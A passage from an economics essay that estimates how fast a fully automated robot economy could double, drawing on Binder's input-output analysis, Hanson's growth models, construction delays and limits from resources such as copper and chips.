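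Current prices reflect what inputs cost at today's scale. A critic of *The Industrial Explosion* objected that robot factories need energy and raw materials, whose prices would soar as demand grew. One of the authors replied that the estimate implicitly accounts for resource costs, because the value that capital adds could take the form of newly mined materials. This accounts for resources at their present cost, which may well hold for the first doubling. But by the fifth, the economy would need 32 times as much steel a year, and forecasters can't work out what that would cost from current prices.

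The supply of parts also limits how fast robots can be built. According to *How fast could robot production scale up*, by the research institute Epoch AI, suppliers of high-precision reducers, a kind of gearbox, can currently support about 500,000 humanoid robots a year. This is about 30 times present output, and Epoch AI expects suppliers to expand capacity as demand grows. But at current capacity, the 7.6 million robots in the earlier calculation would take about 15 years to build, however quickly each one paid for itself.

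Davidson and Hadshar also assume an unlimited supply of AI to control the robots, which in practice means an unlimited supply of computers. Using Binder's figure for the human brain's computing power, one robot working around the clock needs about a thirtieth of a $425,000 server, or $14,000. Plausible estimates of the brain's computing power span a factor of 10,000. If a robot needed ten times as much computing, its share of the server would cost more than its body.

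Finally, neither method allows for consumption. In another reply, one author said that the analysis "implicitly assumes 100% reinvestment" and that robots would multiply five times more slowly if people kept reinvesting only a fifth of output. At that rate of reinvestment, and with a tenth of capital wearing out each year, US manufacturing capital would not grow.

### Hanson's early estimates

Estimates of rapid doubling go back at least to *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, by the economist Robin Hanson (2001). He calculated that the world economy would grow at 4.3 percent a year without machines that could replace people and at 45 percent with them. With the machines, it would double every 18 months instead of every 16 years. He assumed that new capital starts work at once and never wears out.

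His result looks like confirmation of the newer estimates, and Binder lists it among those that agree with his own. But the growth in Hanson's model has a different cause. Computers take over labour's share of output, which brings their own to 0.27, and other capital has a share of 0.5. General technology improves by 1 percent a year. Computer prices halve every two years, which is a continuous decline of 0.35 per year. The growth rate is then

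g = (0.01 + 0.27 × 0.35) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) ≈ 0.45

If computer prices stopped falling, the same formula would give a growth rate of about 0.04, no faster than before. If general technology were fixed as well, growth would stop, because the two shares add up to less than 1, so adding capital brings diminishing returns. Davidson and Hadshar get a similar doubling time from machines that build machines at constant cost, but the similarity is a coincidence.

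Hanson's estimate is also sensitive to the shares. Raising them all by a fifth cuts the doubling time from 18 months to less than six. If jobs that only people can do still account for a twentieth of output, the doubling time rises to 27 months.

Hanson later proposed a much faster pace in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, this time extrapolating from history. He estimated that the human population doubled about every 250,000 years among hunter-gatherers and every 900 years among farmers, and that the industrial economy doubles about every 15 years. Growth therefore sped up about 250-fold with farming and 60-fold with industry. Another jump of that size, he wrote, would bring the doubling time down to between a week and a month, though dividing 15 years by those factors gives about three weeks to three months. He extrapolated from two jumps and did not calculate what it takes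 to build a machine. In the same article, Hanson explained why machine workers would speed up growth. He thought that building them as fast as the economy needed could easily double or quadruple growth, which by itself would mean a doubling time of roughly four to eight years. He expected falling computer prices and faster innovation to push growth higher still, but did not estimate by how much. Together, he thought, these effects could make the economy double much faster than it ever has.

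A critic of Hanson wrote on the economics website Econlib (2016) that the world economy would "never double in size annually, much less monthly," because of political, economic, technological and social bottlenecks. The critic did not say how much any of these would slow growth, but forecasters can estimate the effect of some. If permits and other approvals delayed all new capital by two years, the doubling time for plants that run day and night would rise from 1.2 years to 2.2 years. That delay would prevent annual doubling, but the economy would still grow about ten times as fast as today.

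## Adding the factories and machines that robots need

An economy that doubles its robots also has to expand its steelworks, electricity supply and building firms, and some of these need far more capital than others. A single ratio of capital to output hides these differences because it combines lathes, power stations and motorways into one total. To work out how fast the industries can all grow together, a forecaster needs data on what each one requires from the others.

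### What industries need from one another

Governments already keep such a record in their input-output tables. The entries for aluminium smelting, for example, show the dollar value of the ore and electricity the industry uses up in a year. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment each industry owns.

The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and US military planners later used it to study how fast industry could return to making arms. According to Binder, Leontief projected in 1945 the country's steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. That projection was good, but an economy that doubles every year would change more in five years than the US economy has since 1950.

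Suppose that every industry grows at the same rate g and that people consume nothing. Everything the economy makes then has one of three uses:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists the yearly output of each industry. Ax is the output that industries use up in production, such as the electricity a smelter uses. Dx is the output that replaces worn-out capital. B gives the capital each industry needs per unit of yearly output, so Bx is the economy's whole capital stock. gBx is the new capital the economy has to build in a year to grow at rate g.

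A higher g requires more new capital from the same output. If g is low, some of every product remains after all three uses. As g rises, the remainder shrinks, and if the industries have the right relative sizes, it reaches zero for every product at once. At any higher rate, some product runs short no matter how large each industry is relative to the others. The g that solves the equation is therefore the fastest constant rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests all its net output. Economists call it the von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out how to calculate it.

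Collecting terms, with I for the identity matrix, gives

(I − A − D)⁻¹Bx = x/g

The left side is the total production needed to build the economy's capital from scratch, including everything that suppliers and their own suppliers use up. The right side is 1/g years of output. So 1/g is the payback time of the economy as a whole.

### An economy with two industries

Suppose an economy produces only machines and electricity, and its machines never wear out. To make one machine a year, the machine industry needs 0.8 machines as capital and uses 0.2 units of electricity. To produce one unit of electricity a year, the power industry needs 2.5 machines as capital.

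If the economy makes 100 machines a year, its machine works contain 80 machines. They use 20 units of electricity, which takes another 50 machines in power stations. The economy therefore owns 130 machines and builds 100 a year, so

g = 1 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 2.5) = 1/1.3 ≈ 0.77 per year

and the number of machines doubles in about 11 months. To keep the two industries in proportion, managers send about 62 of every 100 new machines to the machine works and 38 to the power stations. Growing at 1.0 per year would take 130 new machines a year, 30 more than the economy can build. Growing at 0.5 would take 65 and leave 35 for other purposes.

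The machine works has 80 machines and makes 100 more a year. That is a growth rate of 1.25 per year, which means doubling in under seven months, but the machine works could grow that fast only while the power stations had spare capacity. A forecaster who visited only the machine works would predict that rate without accounting for the limit on power.

If electricity needs twice as much capital, 5 machines per unit instead of 2.5, the growth rate falls to 1/(0.8 + 1.0), or 0.56, and doubling takes 15 months. The effect is this large because power stations hold more than a third of all the machines. If an industry held only 2 percent of them, doubling its need for capital would slow growth by only about 2 percent. An industry's effect on growth depends on how much capital it and its suppliers tie up, which a forecaster can't infer from the industry's share of sales.

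### Growth rates from US data

*The AI Industrial Explosion* does the same calculation with US data. The latest detailed tables cover 402 industries in 2017, and Binder uses 398 of them. He counts about $27 trillion of private buildings and equipment, and adds $7 trillion of public roads, water systems and power utilities because private firms depend on them. Equipment typically loses 10 to 20 percent of its value a year and buildings 2 to 4 percent.

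The 2017 tables have no entries for general-purpose robots or for the computers that would direct them, so Binder constructs both industries. His robot industry buys a blend of the inputs used by makers of machinery, electronics, vehicles and electrical equipment, and its factories resemble car plants. Replacing a dollar of yearly wages takes about 5 cents' worth of data centre and, if the work is physical, another 10 cents' worth of robot.

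The growth rate also depends on how many hours existing plants run. The US Census Bureau asks manufacturers how much they could produce by filling their existing shifts, and how much in a national emergency, running around the clock with realistic downtime. Binder adds a theoretical maximum, with every plant running every hour of the week.

| How fully plants run | Growth rate with free labour | With the cost of robots and computing | With ten times that cost |
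|---|---|---|---|
| As they do now | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| Full capacity within existing shifts | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Emergency utilization | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Every hour of the week | 1.38 | 1.26 | 0.69 |

Including the cost of robots and computing, the economy doubles in 1.2 years at present operating hours, in 10 or 11 months at emergency utilization and in less than seven months without any downtime. Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the last two. Emergency utilization is the safer basis for a forecast, because furnaces have to cool and cutting tools wear out even when robots operate them. Construction crews now average 40 hours a week, so eliminating downtime would require running the same cranes and excavators for more than four times as many hours.

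Binder also assumes that machines age at the same rate however hard they work. If wear rose in proportion to output, the free-labour rate would fall by about 0.025 at emergency utilization and by 0.09 at the maximum, neither of which would change the results much.

The lowest free-labour rate, 0.61, is higher than the 0.48 found by dividing US manufacturers' value added by their capital, even though Binder counts power stations and roads as capital and subtracts wear, which both lower the rate. One likely reason is that an economy at its von Neumann growth rate makes only what it needs to expand. Much of that is construction, and construction firms own little equipment for the amount they build.

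### How much the cost of robots matters

In Binder's own table, a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips reduces growth at emergency utilization from 0.79 to 0.46 per year, which lengthens the doubling time from under 11 months to 18. A forecaster who ignored this difference would overestimate output after ten years by a factor of 27. The table therefore does not support the claim in his later essay that such an increase would not affect the growth rate significantly, though he may mean only that the economy would still grow more than ten times as fast as today's.

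Costs could also rise more than tenfold, because the brain's computing power is so uncertain. In a simple one-industry model that matches the three emergency rates, growth would be below 0.1 per year if robots and computing cost a hundred times as much. If robots and computers lost 15 percent of their value a year, the economy would not grow at all.

Binder, who comments online as djbinder, accepts that if computing costs were a thousand times higher, they "could be a strong drag on economic growth." He expects such a drag to be brief because the cost of running AI keeps falling, but this argument again relies on improving technology. Anyone forecasting with fixed technology has to choose what level of computing costs to assume.

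Cheaper robots, however, would hardly raise growth, because other capital would cost as much as before. Even if robots and computers cost nothing, growth at emergency utilization would rise only from 0.79 to 0.85.

### What the fastest-growing economy makes

Solving for x gives the required size of each industry. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, six industries that make up about a tenth of US output today would make up more than 60 percent.

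| Industry | Share of output today | Share at maximum growth |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Fabricated metal products | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |
| Robots | – | 1.4% |
| Data centres | – | 0.5% |

For every dollar's worth of robots, this economy produces about $14 worth of construction and $12 worth of machinery. The growth rate therefore depends mainly on how quickly the economy can put up buildings and fill them with equipment. These figures use 2017 prices, which would change a great deal as the economy shifted towards heavy industry, so Binder advises against taking the figures literally. The shift would take several years.

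To check whether the US is unusual, Binder repeated the free-labour calculation, with plants running as they do now, for 18 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. He set aside the results for Britain, because its capital figures look faulty, and Ireland, because multinationals book so much profit there that its output appears far too large for its factories. In the other 16 countries, the growth rate ranges from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France and averages 0.54, so the doubling time is between 1 and 1.8 years.

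The US figure in this comparison is 0.54 instead of 0.61 because the international tables divide the economy into only 45 industries. Merging industries hides differences that matter for growth. If statisticians combine machine-tool making, which needs little capital, with a neighbouring industry that needs a lot, the tools appear to take more capital to make than they do.

The rough agreement between countries is reassuring. France and Germany make similar goods in similar ways, so much of the gap between them probably comes from how their statisticians value old buildings and machines. A margin of about ±0.1 per year seems reasonable for the US figure too. The list also leaves out China, which has more factories than any country on it.

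### Allowing for construction time

These growth rates assume that new capital starts work as soon as someone makes it. The earlier formula for construction time corrects this. If capital waits τ years to start work, a rate that would be *a* without any delay becomes

g = a × e^(−gτ)

Because g appears on both sides, the simplest way to solve the equation is to guess a value, put it into the right side, and repeat with each result. With the emergency rate of 0.79 and a delay of half a year, a first guess of 0.79 gives 0.53, 0.53 gives 0.61, and after a few more rounds the answer settles at about 0.59. The delay raises the doubling time from under 11 months to 14.

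*The AI Industrial Explosion* uses separate delays for buildings and equipment. The table shows the growth rate at emergency utilization, with the cost of robots and computing included.

| Delay for equipment | Buildings: none | 3 months | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| 5 weeks | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| 3 months | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
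| 6 months | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.46 |

When buildings and equipment both have a six-month delay, the rate is 0.58, almost exactly what the one-line formula gives. A forecaster without a model of 398 industries can therefore use the formula with a single average delay for all capital. A simple average of the two delays is adequate because buildings and equipment have about equal weight in the fastest-growing economy.

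Growth depends on the average delay between spending on a factory and opening it. This is shorter than the construction time because builders add materials throughout the project. If spending is even, the average delay is half the construction time. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, so its average delay would be under three months. Most factories take one to two years to build, so theirs would be six months to a year.

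If robots build no faster than people do now, the materials in a two-year project wait about a year on average before it is finished. If equipment takes five weeks to deliver and install, the economy then grows at 0.59 per year. If robot crews working day and night finish in six months, as Binder thinks plausible, the rate is about 0.70. Either way, the economy doubles in about a year. Even if construction took four years on average, the economy would double every year and a half.

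Binder's summary also gives a rate of 0.59, but the match is a coincidence. His figure assumes average delays of six months for buildings and one month for equipment, along with higher costs for mining and energy.

After construction ends, engineers may spend months adjusting a chip factory or a smelter before it works properly. Binder later gave each industry its own delays, including this adjustment period. If robots match the fastest projects on record and no one has to wait for permits, that version gives 0.68 per year at emergency utilization, so the extra detail makes little difference to the average.

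As in the estimates from factory values, delays matter more when growth is fast. Doubling the output of each unit of capital raises growth from 0.59 to 0.97 with a delay of half a year, but only from 0.37 to 0.54 with a delay of two years.

### Choosing methods that suit cheap labour

The analysis so far assumes that every industry keeps the production methods it used in 2017. Firms chose those methods when labor was expensive and capital was cheap. In an economy that builds its own workers, labor would be cheap and capital expensive. Robots and computers would do a job for roughly 8 percent of the present wage, and leaving a machine idle would be costly because it could otherwise help double the economy within a year.

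Binder argues that the economy would grow considerably faster if firms could choose again. In the third part of his study, he estimates how much faster, assuming that firms use only methods that already exist or that industry has used before.

The best-supported change is to stop buying things that only human workers need. Offices are the largest saving, but factories would also no longer need parking, payroll software or drivers' cabs in vehicles. Removing all of these raises the growth rate from 0.68 to 0.88.

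Binder then considers three less certain changes. The first is that AI could manage ordinary plants as well as the best ones. In a typical manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile produces about 50 percent more than the average plant from the same inputs. About a third of the spread between good and bad plants comes from things AI could supply, such as better management and research, so he counts only that part. The gain is modest, partly because good management often saves labour, which is already cheap.

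Firms could also build less durable capital. If the economy doubles every year, it grows a billionfold during the life of a machine that lasts 30 years. The machine is a negligible part of the capital stock for almost all of that time, so most of what its owner paid for durability is wasted. Lighter machines that wear out sooner would be better for growth. Binder's more ambitious figures rely on an AI model, Claude, to judge how far designers could cut each type of capital, and he says that no measurements support these figures.

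The third change is to use more labour and less machinery. A firm that bought an expensive machine to avoid hiring ten people might now do better with robots and hand tools. In Binder's model, half of all industries cut the machinery and buildings they need per unit of output by more than half. This result relies on estimates of how firms respond to small changes in wages, which he applies to a fall of more than 90 percent.

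### Older methods and faster growth

Factories of the past offer more direct evidence about labour-intensive production. The US has published input-output tables since 1947, and the growth rate they imply if labour is free has more than halved over seventy years. Most technical progress in manufacturing has replaced workers with machinery, which raised output per worker but also the capital needed per tonne of steel. A 1947 mill with fifty workers and simple equipment would be a good business in a robot economy, even though it would be a poor one today.

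The growth rate can therefore change even when technology is fixed, because producers who know several ways to make something can switch to whichever is cheapest at current prices. For each product, Binder's model uses the cheapest available method from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 or 2017. Only 97 of the 398 industries have more than one method available, because most modern products have no counterpart in the older tables. The model always uses 2017 methods for robots and computers.

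The table compares the results. All of them assume emergency utilization and fast construction, and include the cost of robots and computing.

| Production methods | Growth rate (per year) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 methods | 0.68 | 12 months |
| Without what only human workers need | 0.88 | 9 months |
| Also with better management, less durable capital and more labour | 1.28 to 1.41 | 6 to 6½ months |
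| Older methods for the most comparable products, without what only human workers need | 1.12 | 7½ months |
| Older methods for all 97 industries, with better management and less durable capital as well | 1.69 to 1.84 | 4½ to 5 months |

Binder's central estimate is that the economy could grow at between 1 and 2 per year, doubling every four to eight months. The lower half of that range has much better support. A rate of 1.12 requires only that robots do not need offices and that factories can make goods such as electricity and aluminium as they once did. Binder compares these goods by weight or energy content. A rate close to 2 requires all the less certain changes to work together, each about as well as he hopes.

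He also has not recalculated the cost of mining for these new methods, which would use a different mix of materials. For a cautious forecast that assumes fixed technology, the 2017 methods are the better choice, though the faster rates suggest that any error in the forecast is likely to be an underestimate.

### How far to trust the tables

The data's lack of detail is a bigger problem than its age. If the growth rate has halved in seventy years, it has fallen by about 1 percent a year, so tables from 2017 would give a rate roughly a tenth too high for the factories of 2026. The data on what industries buy covers 398 separate industries, but the data on the capital they own combines them into only about 70 groups, so Binder has to assume that every industry within a group needs the same capital per dollar of output.

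Another concern is that the entries are in dollars, while growth depends on physical quantities, such as tonnes of material and kilowatt-hours of electricity. General changes in price don't affect the calculated growth rate. If electricity doubled in price in the two-industry economy, a machine would use 0.4 dollars' worth of it instead of 0.2, but each dollar's worth would take only 1.25 machines to produce instead of 2.5. The product of the two would still be 0.5, so the growth rate would still be 0.77.

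Errors occur when buyers pay different prices for the same thing. Suppose the machine works pay half the average price for electricity, as large industrial customers sometimes do. The table would then show 0.1 where the physical amount is 0.2, and the calculated growth rate would be 0.95 instead of 0.77. Errors also occur when one entry covers different kinds of goods. A dollar spent on chips for washing machines counts the same as a dollar spent on the most advanced processors, although the two need very different factories.

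The model assumes that production methods stay fixed. This pushes the estimate down because firms would in fact replace inputs that became expensive, but it also pushes the estimate up because it implies that every industry can become a thousand times larger by building a thousand copies of what it has. The model also treats the US as a closed economy, so it assumes that domestic factories could make everything the country now imports, using the methods of the most similar American industry.

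The von Neumann growth rate is also a maximum. One reader who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), thought Binder's analyses showed that an industrial explosion was possible but gave very little evidence about how likely it was. This is a fair reading, because the calculation shows how fast an economy could grow if investors had already built every industry to the right size and kept reinvesting everything. The tables contain no information about whether investors would do this.

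### Whether chips could hold everything else back

An economy can depend on an industry that makes up very little of its output, and chipmaking is the most obvious candidate. *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* gives two reasons to expect slow progress. First, only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, which cost about $300 million and weigh 180 tons each. Second, chipmakers have to learn how to avoid defects. Making a chip takes thousands of steps, which interact in ways that engineers do not fully understand, so even a perfect analyst would have to run real silicon through the factory to find out what goes wrong.

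When a reader raised a similar worry about his study, djbinder replied that chipmaking accounts for too little of the economy's capital to hold growth back, even on pessimistic assumptions about its cost. He added that long lead times only mean the industry has to be larger. If the economy grows at 0.59 per year and a printing machine takes two years to build, manufacturers have to start about three machines for every one they deliver. He also admitted that he had not investigated chips in detail and might have missed a bottleneck hidden inside a larger industry.

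The reply answers the objection if the problem with chips is their cost. Doubling the cost of something that uses a fiftieth of the economy's capital slows growth by about 2 percent, as in the two-industry economy. But an industry with a small share of the economy can still limit growth if more spending cannot make it expand faster. Suppose that every robot needs a certain amount of computing, and that chip production can grow at no more than 0.2 per year, regardless of spending. The number of robots would then eventually grow at 0.2 per year too, even though data centres account for only half a percent of output.

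The evidence suggests high costs and a slow start more than a permanent limit of that kind. ASML's machines are made in factories, and more of those factories can be built. A chipmaker needs time to learn to avoid defects in each new type of plant, but copying a working plant lets it start with some of that knowledge. These difficulties are a better reason to lengthen the estimated time for the first few doublings than to lower the estimated long-run growth rate.

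Manufacturers can also make less advanced chips without ASML's best machines, although each robot would then need more chips and more electricity. If that made computing ten times as expensive, the economy would still grow faster than the 0.46 per year in Binder's tenfold test, because that test raises the price of the robots as well. Both growth rates assume emergency utilization and exclude construction delays.

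## Adding materials and other things that cannot be manufactured

The growth rates from the input-output tables assume that an economy can become a thousand times larger by building a thousand copies of what it has. Builders can copy a steelworks, but not the ore deposit that supplies it or the land it stands on, so later steelworks must use poorer ore and worse sites. How much this slows growth depends mainly on whether capital can replace the missing resource, which economists have argued about for fifty years.

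### A fixed resource in the growth model

Suppose production needs a fixed resource, such as land, and the economy has an amount X of it. The simplest way to include it is

Y = A × Z^(1−β) × X^β

Here Z is total capital, including robots, and A is the level of technology. The exponent β is the share of income that goes to the resource's owners. If β were zero, this would be the AK model. When β is above zero, output per unit of capital falls as capital accumulates, because more machines share the same X. If people keep saving the same share of output, each doubling of capital multiplies gross growth (the growth rate before subtracting wear) by 2^(−β).

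Trammell and Korinek put the share of natural resources in income at less than 5 percent. If β is 5 percent, each doubling of capital cuts gross growth by 3.4 percent, and ten doublings cut it by 29 percent. Gross growth halves after 1/β doublings, or 20 in this case, when the economy has about a million times as much capital as it started with.

The table shows growth after subtracting wear. Gross growth starts at 0.80 per year and a tenth of capital wears out each year, so the economy at first doubles about once a year.

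| Resource's share of income | Growth rate at the start | After 3 doublings | After 10 doublings | After 20 doublings | Growth stops after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 60 doublings |
| 10% | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 30 doublings |
| 20% | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.10 | – | 15 doublings |
| One third | 0.70 | 0.30 | – | – | 9 doublings |

If the resource's share is 5 percent, the first ten doublings take about 12 years instead of 10, and the first 20 take about 31 years instead of 20. A forecaster looking a decade ahead could then leave the resource out and make only a modest error, but the error would be serious if the share were 20 percent.

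This bears on a common criticism of the AK model. Groth and Schou (2002) call such models "knife-edge" because they need exactly constant returns to everything the economy can produce, an assumption that seems arbitrary. *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, uses the same criticism to cast doubt on forecasts of explosive growth. If the exponent on capital is even slightly below 1, growth does eventually fade, but this can take a long time. An exponent of 0.95 gives almost the same forecast as an exponent of 1 for the first several doublings.

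Technology changes the long run completely. The growth rate of output in this model is

g_Y = g_A + (1−β) × g_Z + β × g_X

In the long run, capital and output grow at the same rate g, which gives

g = g_X + g_A/β

If neither technology nor the supply of the resource improves, growth ends. If technology improves by 1 percent a year and β is 5 percent, output grows by 20 percent a year forever. Trammell and Korinek note that full automation would raise capital's share of income from 33 to 95 percent, which would raise the long-run growth rate more than tenfold. Slow technical progress is therefore enough to keep a resource-limited economy growing quickly, though growth in the table's economy would still slow from 0.70 to about 0.20 per year.

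The same formula covers a resource that people use up, such as oil, but g_X is then negative. If extraction falls by 2 percent a year, the economy grows at 18 percent with the same technical progress and shrinks by 2 percent without it.

### When capital cannot replace the resource

This model has an elasticity of substitution of 1 between capital and the resource, so enough extra capital can always make up for a shortage. With an elasticity below 1, it can't. Let z and y be capital and output as multiples of their present levels. With X and technology fixed,

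y = [(1−β) × z^ρ + β]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

and σ is the elasticity. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative and z^ρ shrinks towards zero as capital accumulates. Output then approaches a ceiling of β^(1/ρ) times its present level. For a share of 5 percent and an elasticity of 0.5, the ceiling is 20 times today's output, however many robots the economy builds. The ceiling is proportional to X, so only a larger supply of the resource, or better technology, would raise it.

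The next table compares the two cases, again starting from gross growth of 0.80 and a resource share of 5 percent.

| Capital (multiple of today's) | Growth rate, elasticity 1 | Growth rate, elasticity 0.5 | Output, elasticity 0.5 | Resource's share of income, elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 1.9 | 10% |
| 8 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 5.9 | 30% |
| 32 | 0.57 | 0.21 | 12.5 | 63% |
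| 128 | 0.53 | 0.01 | 17.4 | 87% |

After one doubling, the two economies' growth rates differ by only 0.01, which is too small to detect statistically. After seven doublings, one economy is growing at 0.53 per year and the other has almost stopped growing. Both started with the same small resource share, so we can't tell from that share alone which one resembles the real world.

How the share changes would be a better clue, because the share rises when the elasticity is below 1 and the resource becomes scarcer. Trammell and Korinek report that the share is not appreciably rising. But whatever the elasticity, the share stays constant when the resource's effective supply keeps pace with the economy. As the economy has grown, mining companies have opened new mines and engineers have learned to use less metal in each product, both of which increase effective supply. The flat share is therefore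 good evidence that supply has kept up, but we can infer little from it about what would happen if supply fell behind.

Trammell and Korinek use an elasticity of 1, following Hanson. They think a hard limit is unlikely to matter in the foreseeable future, but they consider it optimistic to assume no drag at all, which is roughly what an elasticity above 1 implies. Their choice is a sensible compromise for a theoretical review, but nobody has measured the elasticity, and anyone forecasting beyond about five doublings should also try a lower value.

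### Fifty years of argument about substitution

The theory dates from 1974, just after the first oil crisis, when several economists asked whether an economy could keep going on a finite stock of a resource it needed. *The Optimal Depletion of Exhaustible Resources*, by Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal, showed that the answer depends heavily on the elasticity. If it is below 1, output can never exceed a fixed multiple of the resource used that year, so a finite stock can support only a finite total output over all future time, unless technology improves. If the elasticity is above 1, the economy can do without the resource.

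Solow studied the case in between, where the elasticity is 1. He found that people can keep consumption constant forever while using less and less of the resource, even if technology never improves, provided that capital never wears out and earns a larger share of income than the resource does. The result shows how much the elasticity matters even when the supply is shrinking, though constant consumption is far short of annual doubling.

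Stiglitz (1974), in *Growth with Exhaustible Natural Resources*, began with the failed nineteenth-century predictions that a shortage of land would end growth. He asked whether those who foresaw imminent doom had the date wrong or had left out something fundamental. He named technical change, the substitution of capital for resources, and returns to scale as forces that offset scarcity. If a forecast holds technology fixed and assumes that doubling all inputs only doubles output, substitution is the only one of these forces left.

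Economists still disagree about how much substitution is possible. In a lecture the same year, Solow expected "quite a lot of substitutability" between exhaustible resources and things people can renew or make. *The Entropy Law and the impossibility of perpetual economic growth* (2013) criticizes him for treating the switch from a depleted resource to a new one as if it had no thermodynamic consequences. The criticism is partly right, because every substitute takes materials and energy to produce, but the laws of thermodynamics don't determine whether the amounts are small or large.

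According to *Do Mature Economies Grow Exponentially?* (2016), neoclassical economists generally assume that capital can replace natural resources, while ecological economists regard the two mainly as complements. Neumayer (2025), in *Resources, the environment, and economic growth*, concludes that the dispute depends on beliefs about future substitution and technical progress that no evidence could falsify. That conclusion seems too pessimistic for the next few doublings, which engineers can study metal by metal, but fair for a millionfold expansion.

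In *Beneath the Trees*, Benmir, Mori and colleagues (2025) estimated the elasticity of substitution, or how easily other inputs can replace natural capital. They used the results to calculate the social cost of carbon, the damage done by each extra tonne of emissions, and found it highly sensitive to the elasticity in the production of final goods. Growth forecasts are just as sensitive to this elasticity. With a resource share of 5 percent, the ceiling on output is less than 4 times today's level if the elasticity is 0.3, 20 times if it is 0.5, about 1,100 times if it is 0.7 and 500 billion times if it is 0.9.

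Economists can easily be wrong by that much. *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, by Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, collects 3,186 estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour from 121 studies. Correcting for publication bias and two problems of method reduced the average from 0.9 to 0.3. This result does not apply to copper or land, but economists have studied those far less, so a forecaster should not put much trust in a single published elasticity for resources.

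### Why metal costs more as ore gets poorer

Researchers can study metals directly because geologists know roughly how much ore exists at each grade, the proportion of metal in the rock. Miners tend to take rich ore first. They dig up the ore, crush it and separate out a concentrate, which for copper is about 30 percent metal however poor the ore was. Smelters then turn the concentrate into pure metal. Smelting therefore costs the same per tonne of metal for rich and poor ore, while the cost of mining and crushing rises roughly in inverse proportion to the grade, because miners have to process twice as much rock per tonne of metal when the grade halves.

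An appendix to *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses this inverse rule to estimate how much more capital mining would need in a larger economy. Binder wrote the appendix with heavy help from AI and considers it less polished than his main text, so its figures are rough. The rule lies between two published results he cites. A study of 34 metals found that halving the grade raises the energy needed for the whole process, including smelting, by about 50 percent. The other result, for mining and crushing alone, is that halving the grade more than doubles costs, because miners also have to grind poor ore more finely.

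The rule also breaks down at some point for scarce metals such as copper, nickel, zinc and gold. In 1976, the geologist Brian Skinner argued that a small fraction of these metals' atoms form separate mineral grains, in ore with a grade of roughly 0.1 percent or more, which miners can separate from crushed rock. Nearly all the rest are scattered through the crystals of ordinary rock, and a refinery would have to destroy the crystals chemically to extract them. Skinner called the gap between these two forms the mineralogical barrier. Crossing it would take an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy per tonne. Iron and aluminium have no such barrier, because their ore grades decline smoothly into ordinary rock.

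### Copper in a larger economy

Copper is the bulk metal most likely to become a problem. The average grade of mined ore has fallen from about 2 percent in 1900 to 0.5 percent, and the mineralogical barrier is at around 0.1 percent. In Chile, the grade fell by a quarter between 2003 and 2013, while the mines' energy use rose by 46 percent. If the energy needed per tonne of copper is inversely proportional to the grade, it would have risen by a third, but total energy use also depends on how much copper the mines produce.

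People have mined about 800 million tonnes of copper so far, and Binder counts nearly all of it as still in use. Doubling the economy's capital with today's technology would therefore require about another 800 million tonnes.

| Size of economy | Additional copper needed (million tonnes) | Grade of the poorest ore mined | Mining capital per tonne (multiple of today's) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 800 | 0.37% | 1.4 |
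| 5 times | 3,200 | 0.25% | 2.0 |
| 10 times | 7,200 | 0.15% | 3.3 |

At one doubling a year, the economy would reach the last row in a little over three years. The grades and capital costs are Binder's, and the tonnages follow from his assumption that copper use grows with the economy. Known reserves, the ore that companies could mine profitably today, contain 980 million tonnes of copper, enough for the first doubling. A fivefold economy would need more than the 2,100 million tonnes in all identified deposits, so it would depend on new discoveries. Estimates of the total, including undiscovered deposits, are 5,000 to 6,000 million tonnes, less than a tenfold economy would need.

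The multiple of 3.3 is therefore too optimistic. Binder thinks his smooth extrapolation probably breaks down at that point. If copper were used as it is today, an economy ten times the size of ours would run into the barrier. Mining the seabed would barely help, because the richest known area of the Pacific floor holds about 230 million tonnes of copper, roughly ten years' output at the present rate.

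The economy could still grow tenfold, because aluminium can replace copper in most uses. Aluminium conducts 61 percent as well as copper for the same cross-section, so an aluminium wire must have about 1.6 times the area to match a copper one, but it weighs half as much. Most overhead power lines are already aluminium. Motors and transformers can use it too, if designers accept a machine about 1.3 times as large. Binder expects such a machine to be heavier, though a reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* replied that aluminium versions are typically lighter.

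Aluminium production is limited by the electricity needed for smelting, about 15 megawatt-hours per tonne, rather than by ore, since aluminium makes up about 8 percent of the Earth's crust. Replacing 800 million tonnes of copper would take about 400 million tonnes of aluminium. Smelting that much would use about 6,000 terawatt-hours, roughly a fifth of what the world's power stations generate in a year. An economy short of copper can therefore use aluminium instead if it builds more power stations.

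### Rare earths and other minor metals

Rare earths, a group of metals used in electronics and in the strong magnets of electric motors, are not especially rare. Reserves would last more than 230 years at the current extraction rate, and Trammell and Korinek argue that rare earths should never permanently limit growth as long as there is energy to mine and refine them.

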